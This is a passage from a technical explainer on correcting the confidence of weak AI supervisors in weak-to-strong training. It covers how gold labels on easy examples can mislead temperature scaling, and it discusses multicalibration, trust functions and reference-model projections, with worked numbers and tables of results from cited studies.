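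But the experiment doesn't show that calibrated weights are best. Afzali and colleagues chose the formulas by hand and fitted none of them to gold labels. They call their main weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but a weight in that range need not match the weak model's accuracy. If the weak model were as overconfident as the company's supervisor, a temperature of 1.87 would change the two weights in the first row to 0.11 and 0.66, a ratio of 6.1. That ratio lies between those of the formulas that scored 72.7% and 70.1%, so the results don't show whether the correction would help. The formulas also differ in average weight, which may affect how much training changes the student, and each result comes from a single run.

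The same study found that weighting beat filtering. Across two pairs of models and three datasets, students trained with the main weight averaged 72.3%, and those trained on the most confident 30% averaged 68.5%. This agrees with the evidence from Anthropic's curriculum that doubtful labels are worth keeping if they have less influence.

The comparison with an earlier method, which used unweighted weak labels, is less informative. Confidence weighting outperformed that method by about five points on average, but the two methods trained their weak models differently. The weak model used for confidence weighting labeled 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for the other, and more accurate labels could explain much of the improvement.

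## Where do gold labels from easy examples mislead the correction?

Every correction described so far assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on the gold set as on the pool. If a confidence of 0.9 goes with 90% accuracy on the gold examples but not on the pool, the map will be wrong for the pool, however carefully the company fits it. This can easily happen when the gold examples are easier than the pool.

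Gold examples tend to be easy because people can check those reliably. An expert needs a minute to check whether an answer gives the right refund period. Checking an answer about how two clauses of a warranty interact might take an hour, and a second expert might still disagree. With a budget for 500 labels, the company will be tempted to label only answers about refund periods. Weak-to-strong training stands in for a problem where people may be unable to label the hardest examples at all, so easy gold labels may be the only ones available.

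At a confidence $s$, let $c_{\text{easy}}(s)$ and $c_{\text{hard}}(s)$ be the shares of the supervisor's labels that are right on easy and hard examples, and let $h(s)$ be the share of pool labels at that confidence that are hard. The correct value for the pool is

$$c(s) = (1-h(s))\,c_{\text{easy}}(s) + h(s)\,c_{\text{hard}}(s).$$

A map fitted only on easy examples returns $c_{\text{easy}}(s)$, so it is off by $h(s)\,[c_{\text{easy}}(s) - c_{\text{hard}}(s)]$. This error comes from hard examples that get the same score as easy ones but are wrong more often. Hard examples don't cause it if the supervisor gives them lower scores. For example, if it gives them 0.6 and is right on 60% of them, a score of 0.6 is still accurate, although the gold set may contain few such scores to fit the map on.

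### Two worked cases

Suppose the supervisor gives many labels a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of those labels are right on the easy gold examples. The fitted temperature is 1, so the company concludes that its supervisor needs no correction. But on hard examples with the same confidence, only 65% of the labels are right. If the company retains 10,000 labels at 0.9 and half are hard, it expects 1,000 wrong labels. It gets 500 from the easy half and 1,750 from the hard half, so the error rate is 22.5% instead of 10%. The Hoeffding rule doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee holds only when the gold examples and the pool come from the same distribution.

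The damage depends on how many hard examples reach 0.9 confidence. If half the pool is hard, and 60% of easy examples but only 20% of hard ones reach 0.9, then only a quarter of the retained examples are hard and the error rate is about 16%. For half of the retained examples to be hard, three quarters of the pool would have to be hard.

Now suppose that labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right 97% of the time on the easy gold examples. The supervisor looks underconfident, and the fit gives

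$$T = \frac{\log(0.9/0.1)}{\log(0.97/0.03)} = \frac{2.197}{3.476} \approx 0.63.$$

This temperature raises every confidence of 0.9 to 0.97, including those on hard examples, where label accuracy stays at 65%. The gap between confidence and accuracy on hard examples grows from 25 to 32 percentage points, and log loss there rises from 0.87 to 1.25. On easy examples, the correction lowers log loss only from 0.17 to 0.13. It therefore increases the pool's overall log loss once more than about 9% of the labels at that score are on hard examples.

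Binary temperature scaling rarely changes a student's decisions, so the main harm to a student trained on soft labels would be overconfidence. A fixed retention threshold would also let in labels that it used to exclude. At a temperature of 0.63, for example, a raw confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.90, which meets a threshold of 0.9.

### How confidence changes with difficulty

Both cases occur only when confidence responds too little to difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in most of the 11 models tested. In the paper's LifeEval test, a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.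 For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty and found large differences between models. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as much as the chance of being right, and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. It was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest open model in the study and the closest to a typical weak supervisor.

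Which of the two worked cases is more likely depends on the supervisor. On science questions and reading comprehension, which the models mostly answered correctly, all but Llama-3.1-8B were consistently underconfident. A correction fitted on such questions would raise their confidence, as in the second case. Going by Llama-3.1-8B, a small supervisor may be overconfident even on easy gold examples, and the correction would then at least change its confidence in the right direction.

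The effect on hard examples also depends on the choice of calibration map. If we treat the LifeEval averages as single confidences, a temperature of 0.58 raises 0.805 to 0.92. It also lowers 0.342 to 0.24, which is closer to the truth, because sharpening pushes confidences below 0.5 downward. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.02 could fit the easy questions equally well, but it would raise 0.342 to 0.59. The second worked case therefore applies to temperature scaling only where the supervisor is more than 50% confident on hard examples, as it always is with two classes.

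Two smaller findings agree with these results. In *GRACE* (2025), which reveals the clues to a quiz question one at a time, models were overconfident when they had few clues and the question was still hard. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence of three large models was less sensitive to difficulty than people's is.

Hard questions can also weaken discrimination. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mainly to compare English with African languages. It measured the difficulty of each English question by how often up to 5,226 other models got it wrong. The tested models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 over all the English questions, but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. On a larger or smaller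 set of the hardest questions, sized so that the models' accuracy was half that on the full set, ECE was about 0.28 higher than on the full set. The models were confident in many of their wrong answers to these questions. With discrimination this weak, gold labels on such questions would correct little more than the average confidence.

If a researcher calls a question hard because the model under test got it wrong, the model will look overconfident on hard questions even if it is well calibrated overall. Measuring difficulty with other models avoids this problem.

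### A map fitted on easy questions and applied to hard ones

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* provides the most direct test of an easy gold set. It fitted calibration maps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and applied them unchanged to GSMHard, a harder version with larger numbers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the GSM8K questions correctly but only 35% of the GSMHard ones, while Qwen3-4B answered 94% and 70%. Confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives ECE on GSMHard.

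| Model | Correction | None | Fitted on GSM8K | Fitted on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Isotonic | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B | Temperature | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-4B | Isotonic | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |

Both models were already overconfident on the easy questions, so recalibration maps fitted on those questions helped. But they achieved only 15% to 37% of the improvement from maps fitted on hard questions, even though the easy set, GSM8K, supplied 7,473 gold labels and the hard set, GSMHard, only 919.

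Using only gold labels from hard examples can also worsen calibration on easier ones. Maps fitted on GSMHard raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355 with isotonic regression and to 0.379 with temperature scaling. For Qwen, isotonic regression raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.304, while temperature scaling lowered it slightly. These experiments tested recalibration but did not train a student on the corrected confidences.

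Small gold sets of easy examples also contain too few confident mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 97% of easy examples, 50 gold labels will include one or two errors on average, and 22% of the time they will include none. Without any errors, the fitted temperature goes to zero, and every soft label becomes a hard one. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* suggests choosing more of the examples that the model gets wrong. That would provide more errors for fitting the map, but it would also make errors seem more common than they are unless the fit gives those examples less weight.

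Research on images documented similar failures earlier. Yu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that models are much less calibrated when the data shift. Yu's team fitted one temperature on microscope images of cells from four experiments. This lowered a network's average ECE from 26.2% to 9.8% on new images from those experiments. On images from 14 other experiments, the corrected ECE was 13.8%, still much better than without correction. But for one network on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, temperature scaling raised ECE on unseen kinds of damage from 6.3% to 6.5%.

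*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) provides the nearest evidence for the second worked case. It reports that corrections fitted on ordinary images worked well under mild damage but could leave image classifiers worse calibrated than no correction under severe damage. We would expect this harm if a classifier were underconfident on clean images and overconfident on damaged ones. More flexible maps such as isotonic regression also lost much of their advantage over temperature scaling. But a blurred photograph is only a rough analogy for a hard question. For language models, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes fitted temperatures as highly specific to one dataset.

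### Opposite errors behind a low ECE

The company can still miss a problem if its gold set includes some hard examples, because errors on easy and hard examples can cancel, as errors on the two classes did earlier. If labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right 95% of the time on easy examples and 65% of the time on hard ones, a gold set with equal numbers of each gives an ECE of zero. But if 80% of the pool is hard, the accuracy of these labels falls to 71%, so they are overconfident.

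Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested 12 base language models on four datasets to look for overconfidence on some examples that cancels underconfidence on others. They computed the error on each example as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the model's confidence. They then trained a small network to place examples with similar errors near each other, and averaged the errors within each neighborhood. From these averages they identified one group of examples on which the model seemed overconfident and another on which it seemed underconfident, and they checked both groups on held-out data.

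In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error in the worse of the two groups was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. In those 18, that group contained 41% of the test examples on average. One dataset consisted of pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences, much like the data in several weak-to-strong experiments. Qwen3-8B looked only moderately miscalibrated on this dataset overall, but the learned groups showed much larger errors in opposite directions. Splitting the data into its original "helpful" and "harmless" parts did not reveal these errors.

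The groups in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's study may not correspond to easy and hard examples, so the study does not show how often difficulty causes the miscalibration. It does show that a low overall ECE is weak evidence of good calibration across inputs, even for base models. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall ECE but often worsened calibration on examples where it had been good. The study also found that, in several model families, calibration errors varied more between inputs as models grew, perhaps because larger models improve faster on some topics than on others.

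### Disputed and ambiguous gold labels

A company can make its gold set too easy even if it samples examples at random. Suppose two experts check every answer and the company drops those on which they disagree. At a confidence of 0.9, the supervisor might be right on 92% of the undisputed answers and 60% of the disputed ones. If a fifth of the answers at that confidence are disputed, its overall accuracy there is 85.6%. Its accuracy on the remaining gold examples is 92%, so the company would raise the 0.9 confidences when it should lower them. The pool still contains answers that experts would dispute, and the student trains on them.

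Keeping the disputed answers and settling each by majority vote creates a different bias when a question has no single right answer. Suppose 70% of experts would call an answer helpful and 30% would not. The vote labels it "helpful", so a supervisor that assigns 99% confidence to "helpful" is scored as correct on every such answer, even though 0.70 would be a better soft label.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the effect in an artificial example with three groups of points. Two groups have clear labels, and the third is 70% one class and 30% another. They trained a small network on majority labels and fitted a temperature of 0.62 on more majority labels. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, which is the usual test, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true 70:30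 split.

With real images, the bias was less harmful. On a set with about 51 human labels per image, the best temperature for a ResNet-50 was 2.03 when fitted on majority labels and 3.18 when fitted on the full distribution of human labels. ECE against the human labels was 4.97% with no correction, 4.29% with the lower temperature and 1.51% with the higher one. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, a temperature fitted on majority labels beat no correction but left much more overconfidence than necessary. In four of the eight, the researchers had to simulate the human labels.

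The company could avoid this bias without paying for more labels. Tao and colleagues found that one label per example, from a randomly chosen annotator, worked as well as the full distribution. Over many examples on which annotators split 70:30, 70% of these labels will be "helpful", which is the rate the map needs to learn. With only one label per example, the company also has no disagreements to drop.

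But this works only if the disagreement reflects the question and not mistakes by the experts. If there is a right answer and each expert finds it 80% of the time, a calibrated supervisor with 90% confidence will agree with a random expert only

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the time, assuming that their errors are independent. The supervisor looks overconfident when it isn't. For factual questions, then, a vote or a careful second look is better than a single label, while for questions of taste or judgment the vote hides real uncertainty.

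### Checks on an easy gold set

The company can draw a separate reliability diagram for each level of difficulty. It needs to measure difficulty independently of the supervisor's mistakes, for example by how long an expert took on each question or how often other models disagree about the answer. In the first worked case, the plotted points for easy examples would lie on the diagonal, and those for hard examples would lie 25 percentage points below it.

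Splitting the gold set by difficulty makes each estimate less precise. Of the company's 500 gold examples, 250 had a confidence above 0.9. With five equal levels of difficulty, each level has about 50 of these, and the standard error of its accuracy is about five percentage points, which is small enough to notice a gap of 25 points but not one of five. The measure of difficulty may also be poor. Grimbly found that accuracy on a question in English had a correlation of only 0.35 with accuracy on it in African languages, so the hard questions often differed between languages. If nobody can label the hard examples, the diagrams can't include them. A steady fall in accuracy from the easiest gold examples to the less easy ones is a warning, but constant accuracy across them doesn't show that it will hold on harder examples.

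A more direct check is to buy a few gold labels on hard examples, chosen at random from those with high confidence. Even 20 are useful. If a confidence of 0.9 is accurate, five or more of the 20 labels will be wrong only about 4% of the time. If the true accuracy is 65%, five or more will be wrong 88% of the time. Twenty labels are too few to fit a new map, since the estimated accuracy has a standard error of 11 points, but the company can use them to detect that the old map is unreliable.

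This check covers only the examples that experts can label with extra effort, which leaves out the hardest. The extra labels may also be less reliable. Independent expert errors make the supervisor look less accurate than it is, as in the 74% example. But if experts and the supervisor accept the same plausible but wrong answers, their agreement will overstate the supervisor's accuracy, and the company can't detect this from the labels alone.

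Comparing the distributions of the supervisor's confidences on the gold set and the pool requires no labels, so this works even when nobody can label the hard examples. If half the gold examples but only a fifth of the pool have confidences above 0.95, the gold set is not a random sample of the pool. The recalibration map may still be right, because the supervisor may have lowered its confidence on hard examples by the right amount.

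Similar distributions are even less informative. On the mathematics questions, both models were overconfident nearly throughout, so adding each model's ECE to its accuracy gives roughly its average confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, average confidence was about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on GSMHard, while accuracy fell by 47 points. For Qwen3-4B, it was almost exactly 1 on both, while accuracy fell by 24 points. Comparing the scores would have revealed little or no sign of a problem, even though the easy maps failed here.

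Without gold labels on hard examples, the same scores are compatible with any accuracy on those examples. The company can still calculate how much the error rate among the retained labels depends on that accuracy. In the first worked case, half the retained labels are on hard examples. If the supervisor's accuracy on those could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the error rate among all retained labels could be from 10% to 30%. More gold labels on easy examples would not narrow that range.

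## What can be done when one correction does not fit all examples?

If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones when its confidence is 0.9, the company needs information besides the score to correct both. It could use the group an example belongs to, the supervisor's internal activations, or the predictions of another model.

### Separate corrections for separate domains

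The company could fit a separate map for each kind of example. Here, a temperature of 1 for easy questions would leave their 0.9s unchanged, and a temperature of about 3.5 for hard questions would lower their 0.9s to 0.65. The company would need gold labels for both kinds of example and would have to know which kind each example in the pool is.

Yu and colleagues removed the need to know this for new examples. Their multi-domain temperature scaling has three steps:

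1. Fit a separate temperature on the gold examples from each domain, such as each type and severity of image damage.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an example's temperature from the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, using the temperature of its domain as the target.
3. For a new example, predict a temperature from its activations and divide its logits by it.

A blurred photograph then gets roughly the temperature that suited other blurred photographs, even if nobody has recorded that it is blurred. The regression can in principle predict a temperature of zero or below, so a user should set a minimum.

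The table gives the average ECE within each domain for one network, ResNet-50. "New" domains played no part in the fitting.

| Images | Domains | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs | familiar | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Damaged photographs | new | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | familiar | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Microscope images of cells | new | 13.8% | 5.3% |
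| Landmarks | familiar | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Landmarks | new | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Predicted temperatures did better on more than half of the new domains in each dataset and slightly worse on the others. They helped most where a single temperature had left an ECE above 8%. The gain on landmarks may be smaller because some of those domains had only about 150 labeled images for fitting. The company would have the same problem if it divided its 500 gold labels among ten domains, since 50 labels are too few to fit each temperature precisely.

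With two classes, varying the temperature still can't change any hard label, but it can change the order of the confidences and therefore which labels the company keeps. For soft labels, it may not be flexible enough. In groups A and B earlier, the supervisor gave 0.95 to 40% of inputs and 0.30 to the rest, but 54% of A's inputs and only 38% of B's were positive. The best temperature for B alone is about 9.5, which turns 0.95 into 0.58 and 0.30 into 0.48. B's average label is then 0.52, so the student still wrongly accepts the whole group. A separate Platt map has two parameters and can match the true share of positives at both scores. The student then accepts A, rejects B and is right on 58% of inputs, compared with 54% for the single calibrated map and 46% for the raw labels.

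### Multicalibration

Separate maps become impractical when groups overlap. An answer can be long, concern a warranty and be written in Spanish, and ten such yes-or-no traits allow 1,024 combinations. Multicalibration requires accurate probabilities within each of the overlapping groups, but not within every combination of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it to make predictions fair to subgroups of people. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, measure the worst violation as

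$$\max_{c,\,w}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,c(x)\,w(f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,\right]\bigr|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of the positive class and $y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. The function $c$ picks out a group and $w$ picks out a range of scores. Take the earlier case in which errors cancel because a score of 0.8 should be 0.95 on easy examples and 0.65 on equally many hard ones. When $c$ selects only the hard examples, the expression is $0.5 \times (0.65 - 0.80) = -0.075$, which exposes the problem.

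The usual correction finds the group and score range with the largest error, shifts the scores there by the average error, and repeats until no large error remains. Here it would lower the hard scores to 0.65 and raise the easy ones to 0.95. When groups overlap, correcting one can increase the error in another, but every shift lowers the overall squared error on the gold set, so the procedure can't repeat the same shifts forever.

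Checking more groups takes surprisingly few extra labels. With $n$ examples, the uncertainty in the estimated violation is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of groups} \times \text{number of score ranges})}{n}}.$$

Futami and Ishida derive this rate for data without negative labels, but a similar calculation applies to ordinary gold labels. With ten score ranges and 95% confidence, increasing the number of groups from 10 to 1,000 requires only about 56% more labels for the same precision.

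The multicalibration error can be low even when the scores for a small group are far off. The formula weights each group's error by the group's size, so a group with 2% of the examples adds at most 0.005 to the multicalibration error, even if its scores are off by 25 percentage points. Small groups are also the most expensive to check. To measure the gap in a 2% group with 50 gold labels, the company would have to label about 2,500 random examples, unless it could recognize members of the group in advance and sample them directly.

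The company may not need any answers that experts confirmed as wrong. Futami and Ishida show how to estimate each group's error from answers confirmed as correct, the unlabeled pool and the overall share of correct answers. Suppose half the pool is correct, and one group makes up 10% of the pool and contains 12% of the confirmed answers. Correct answers in that group then make up 6% of the pool, so 60% of the group's answers are correct. An average score of 0.8 there would be 20 points too high. But the confirmed answers have to be a random sample of all correct answers, which they won't be if experts confirm mostly easy ones.

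Both papers evaluate the corrected probabilities themselves and not a student trained on them.

### Predicting correctness from the supervisor's activations

Someone still has to choose the groups. A more flexible approach uses gold labels to learn where the supervisor tends to be right, and scores examples accordingly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call such a score a trust function, and they used one in their chess experiment with the Hoeffding rule. Like Colander, a trust function replaces the raw confidence with a new score.

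As a language model produces an answer, each of its layers computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. The trust function is a small neural network that takes as input the weak model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the answer. It learns from a source dataset with gold labels to predict whether an answer is right, then scores the weak model's answers in a different dataset. The student trains on the $n$ answers with the highest scores. The weak model already computes the hidden states when it labels the pool, so scoring takes little extra compute.

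The multiple-choice experiments used MMLU as the source and the training questions of five other datasets as the pools. Four of these datasets (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ) cover science, and SocialIQA covers social situations. The table shows the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter student (OLMo2-13B) with a 1-billion-parameter weak supervisor (OLMo2-1B). All students trained on a given dataset used the same number of examples.

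| Student's training labels | All five datasets | OpenBookQA | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 65.4 | 75.9 |
| Weak, unfiltered | 74.7 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| Weak, highest confidence | 75.1 | 55.4 | 80.0 |
| Weak, highest trust score | 80.9 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Gold | 81.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Recalibrating the raw confidence with an increasing function could not have improved on the 75.1, because it would have selected the same top $n$ examples. The students' targets would also have been the same, because they trained only on the answers, without probabilities.

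About four fifths of the trust score's advantage over confidence comes from OpenBookQA, and that result is doubtful. The trust score separated the weak model's right and wrong answers there with an AUROC of 1.000, although the model answers only about a third of the questions correctly. The AUROC was at least 0.996 on the two ARC datasets, but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. A likely explanation is that the source data overlapped with the pools. MMLU has only about 16,000 questions of its own, but the much larger training set distributed with it includes questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report about 100,000 source examples, which matches the larger set. Unless they removed the overlap, the small network was trained on the right answers to many of the questions it later scored.

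SciQ and SocialIQA are not part of that training set, so they give a fairer test. Across eight students on those two datasets, selecting by trust score beat selecting by raw confidence by 1.0 percentage points on average. It beat selecting by the confidence computed after five solved examples by only 0.2 points.

### Does the learned score carry over to other data?

The next table shows how well the trust score worked for the smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters for multiple-choice questions and chess and 1.7 billion for mathematics.

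| Trained on | Applied to | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SciQ | 0.85 | 0.072 |
| MMLU | SocialIQA | 0.76 | 0.022 |
| MATH | Omni-MATH (harder problems) | 0.83 | 0.114 |
| Chess puzzles | Other chess puzzles | 0.91 | 0.022 |
| Chess puzzles | Five multiple-choice datasets | 0.56 | 0.034 |

Averaged over all five multiple-choice datasets, the MMLU-trained score had an AUROC of 0.92 and an ECE of 0.026, but the probable overlap makes both figures too optimistic. The score carried over reasonably well to new data in the same format. A score trained on chess lost nearly all its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones when applied to multiple-choice questions. Its ECE stayed low, so a company that checked only calibration would have missed the failure. On the harder mathematics problems, discrimination was good but the probabilities were off by 11 points on average. The company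 could use such a score to rank labels, but it would need gold labels from the pool to set a reliable fixed threshold.

For mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students by reinforcement learning on selected Omni-MATH answers and tested them on AIME, a high-school competition. In four pairings of Qwen3 models, students trained on answers selected by trust score scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than those trained on randomly selected answers, and 0.8 to 1.0 points lower than those trained on gold labels. Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards in reinforcement learning are meaningless, so the researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B as the student and Gemma3-1B as the supervisor. They trained the trust function on grade-school problems (GSM8K), then used it to select 500 harder ones from MATH.

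| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Accuracy on MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 45.8% |
| Weak labels, random | 43.0% |
| Weak labels, highest confidence | 41.3% |
| Weak labels, highest trust score | 51.1% |
| Gold labels | 51.7% |

This is better evidence for the method than the OpenBookQA result, though it comes from only one pair of models. The weak labels harmed the student unless they were selected using the trust score, which was trained on easier problems than the ones it was used to score.

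### The preference for easy examples

On chess puzzles, several students did better with trusted weak labels than with the same number of gold labels. One possible reason is that the trust function favors easy puzzles. To test this, the researchers also trained students on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the trusted ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3 students in percent.

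| Student | Random | Random, same difficulty | Highest confidence | Highest trust score | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the gain over random selection for the smallest student, about a third for the next smallest, and none for the two largest. The weak model should label easy puzzles more accurately, so the control group probably also had slightly fewer wrong labels. Even so, the two largest students did no better with it than with random selection.

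The choice of puzzles mattered more than the labels on them. When the researchers replaced the weak model's moves on the trusted puzzles with gold ones, the 14B student scored 43.6%, about the same as before. It reached 48.2% when they trained the students in a chain, with each labeling puzzles for the next larger one. The OLMo2 models were less successful. A 13B student reached 41.5% with the trust score, 40.7% with confidence and 54.5% with gold labels.

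In mathematics, the preference for easy examples was stronger. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, 57% of the selected problems came from the easiest level, which makes up 12% of the pool. Only 3% came from the hardest level, which makes up 32%. A company that wants its student to handle hard questions may not want a training set like this, even if nearly all the labels are right.

The main drawback is the need for gold labels. On chess, the trust score's AUROC rose from 0.76 with 100 labels to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. With 500 labels, the company could expect an AUROC near 0.8 if its task were similar. It might do better with a large public dataset in the same format as its task. The researchers also used gold labels from the pool to decide how many examples to keep. For multiple-choice questions, they kept as many as the weak model had answered correctly, up to 2,000. The company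 could estimate that number well enough from its 500 labels.

### A reference model in place of gold labels

Trust functions and separate maps both need gold-labeled examples that resemble the pool. When nobody can label the hard examples, a better-calibrated model might replace the labels. Kong and colleagues correct one model (the primary) using its disagreements with another (the reference), which they assume is calibrated.

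In their example, both models predict whether an investment will double in value. The primary gives half of the investments a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance, averaging 40%. The reference gives every investment a 50% chance. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the primary must be wrong about at least one of the two groups. The true rates in the two groups must average 50%, but they could be 20% and 80%, 30% and 70%, or many other pairs.

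The method picks the compatible pair closest to the primary's own predictions, which is called a projection. If distance is measured by squared error, the closest pair is 20% and 80%. Using it lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.01, whichever compatible pair is the true one. This improvement is guaranteed only on average over all examples, so predictions for one group can get worse. If the true rates are 30% and 70%, for instance, the squared calibration error falls from 0.04 to 0.01 in the first group and rises from 0 to 0.01 in the second.

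Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible only if the two models contradict each other, meaning that they can't both be calibrated. If the primary's predictions were 30% and 70%, they would average 50% and the method would not change them, even if the true rates were 45% and 55%. The gain also depends on the quality of the reference. If 45% of the investments doubled instead of 50%, the correction to 20% and 80% would not improve the predictions, and if fewer than 45% doubled, it would make them worse.

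With language models, the primary was an instruction-tuned model and the reference was its base version. The researchers ran both on unlabeled questions, rounded the confidences to the nearest 0.01 and counted how often each pair of outputs occurred. They used these counts to compute a corrected answer and confidence for each output of the tuned model, after which they no longer needed the base model. The next table compares how much this method and temperature scaling each reduced the tuned model's ECE. Temperature scaling used 1,531 gold labels for MMLU-Redux and 9,741 for CommonsenseQA.

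| Model | Dataset | Projection, no gold labels | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 73% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Redux | 47% | 86% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 53% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 50% | 78% |
| Ministral-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 66% | 34% |

The projection did better in three of the six cases, even though it uses no gold labels. An uninformative reference that gave every option the same probability reduced ECE by at most about 10%, so the base models supplied useful information. The researchers attribute the weaker results for Llama to its base model, which often assigned unusually low confidence to its answers.

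In practice, the method may still need some gold labels. Its results depend on how finely one rounds the confidences. On MMLU-Redux, the finest rounding lowered Llama's ECE from 0.134 to 0.051 but raised Qwen's from 0.035 to 0.099, and the company can't tell which setting is best without gold labels. It may also want to check that the reference is better calibrated, which took fewer than 200 labels on average in eight of nine cases and 750 in the other. With 200 labels from the pool, the company could fit a temperature instead.

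The projection also gives the same correction to every example with the same answer and confidence, so by itself it can't correct easy and hard examples differently. The company could fit it separately on hard examples, since fitting it needs no labels for them. But this assumes that the base model is calibrated on hard examples, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found base models with low overall error but large errors on particular groups.

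Kong and colleagues correct a strong model's outputs and do not train a student. If the company's supervisor is a chat model with an available base version, the company could use the projection to correct the weak labels before training. It could also use a calibrated supervisor as the reference for the finished student, but that would correct the student's confidences after the student had learned from the weak labels.
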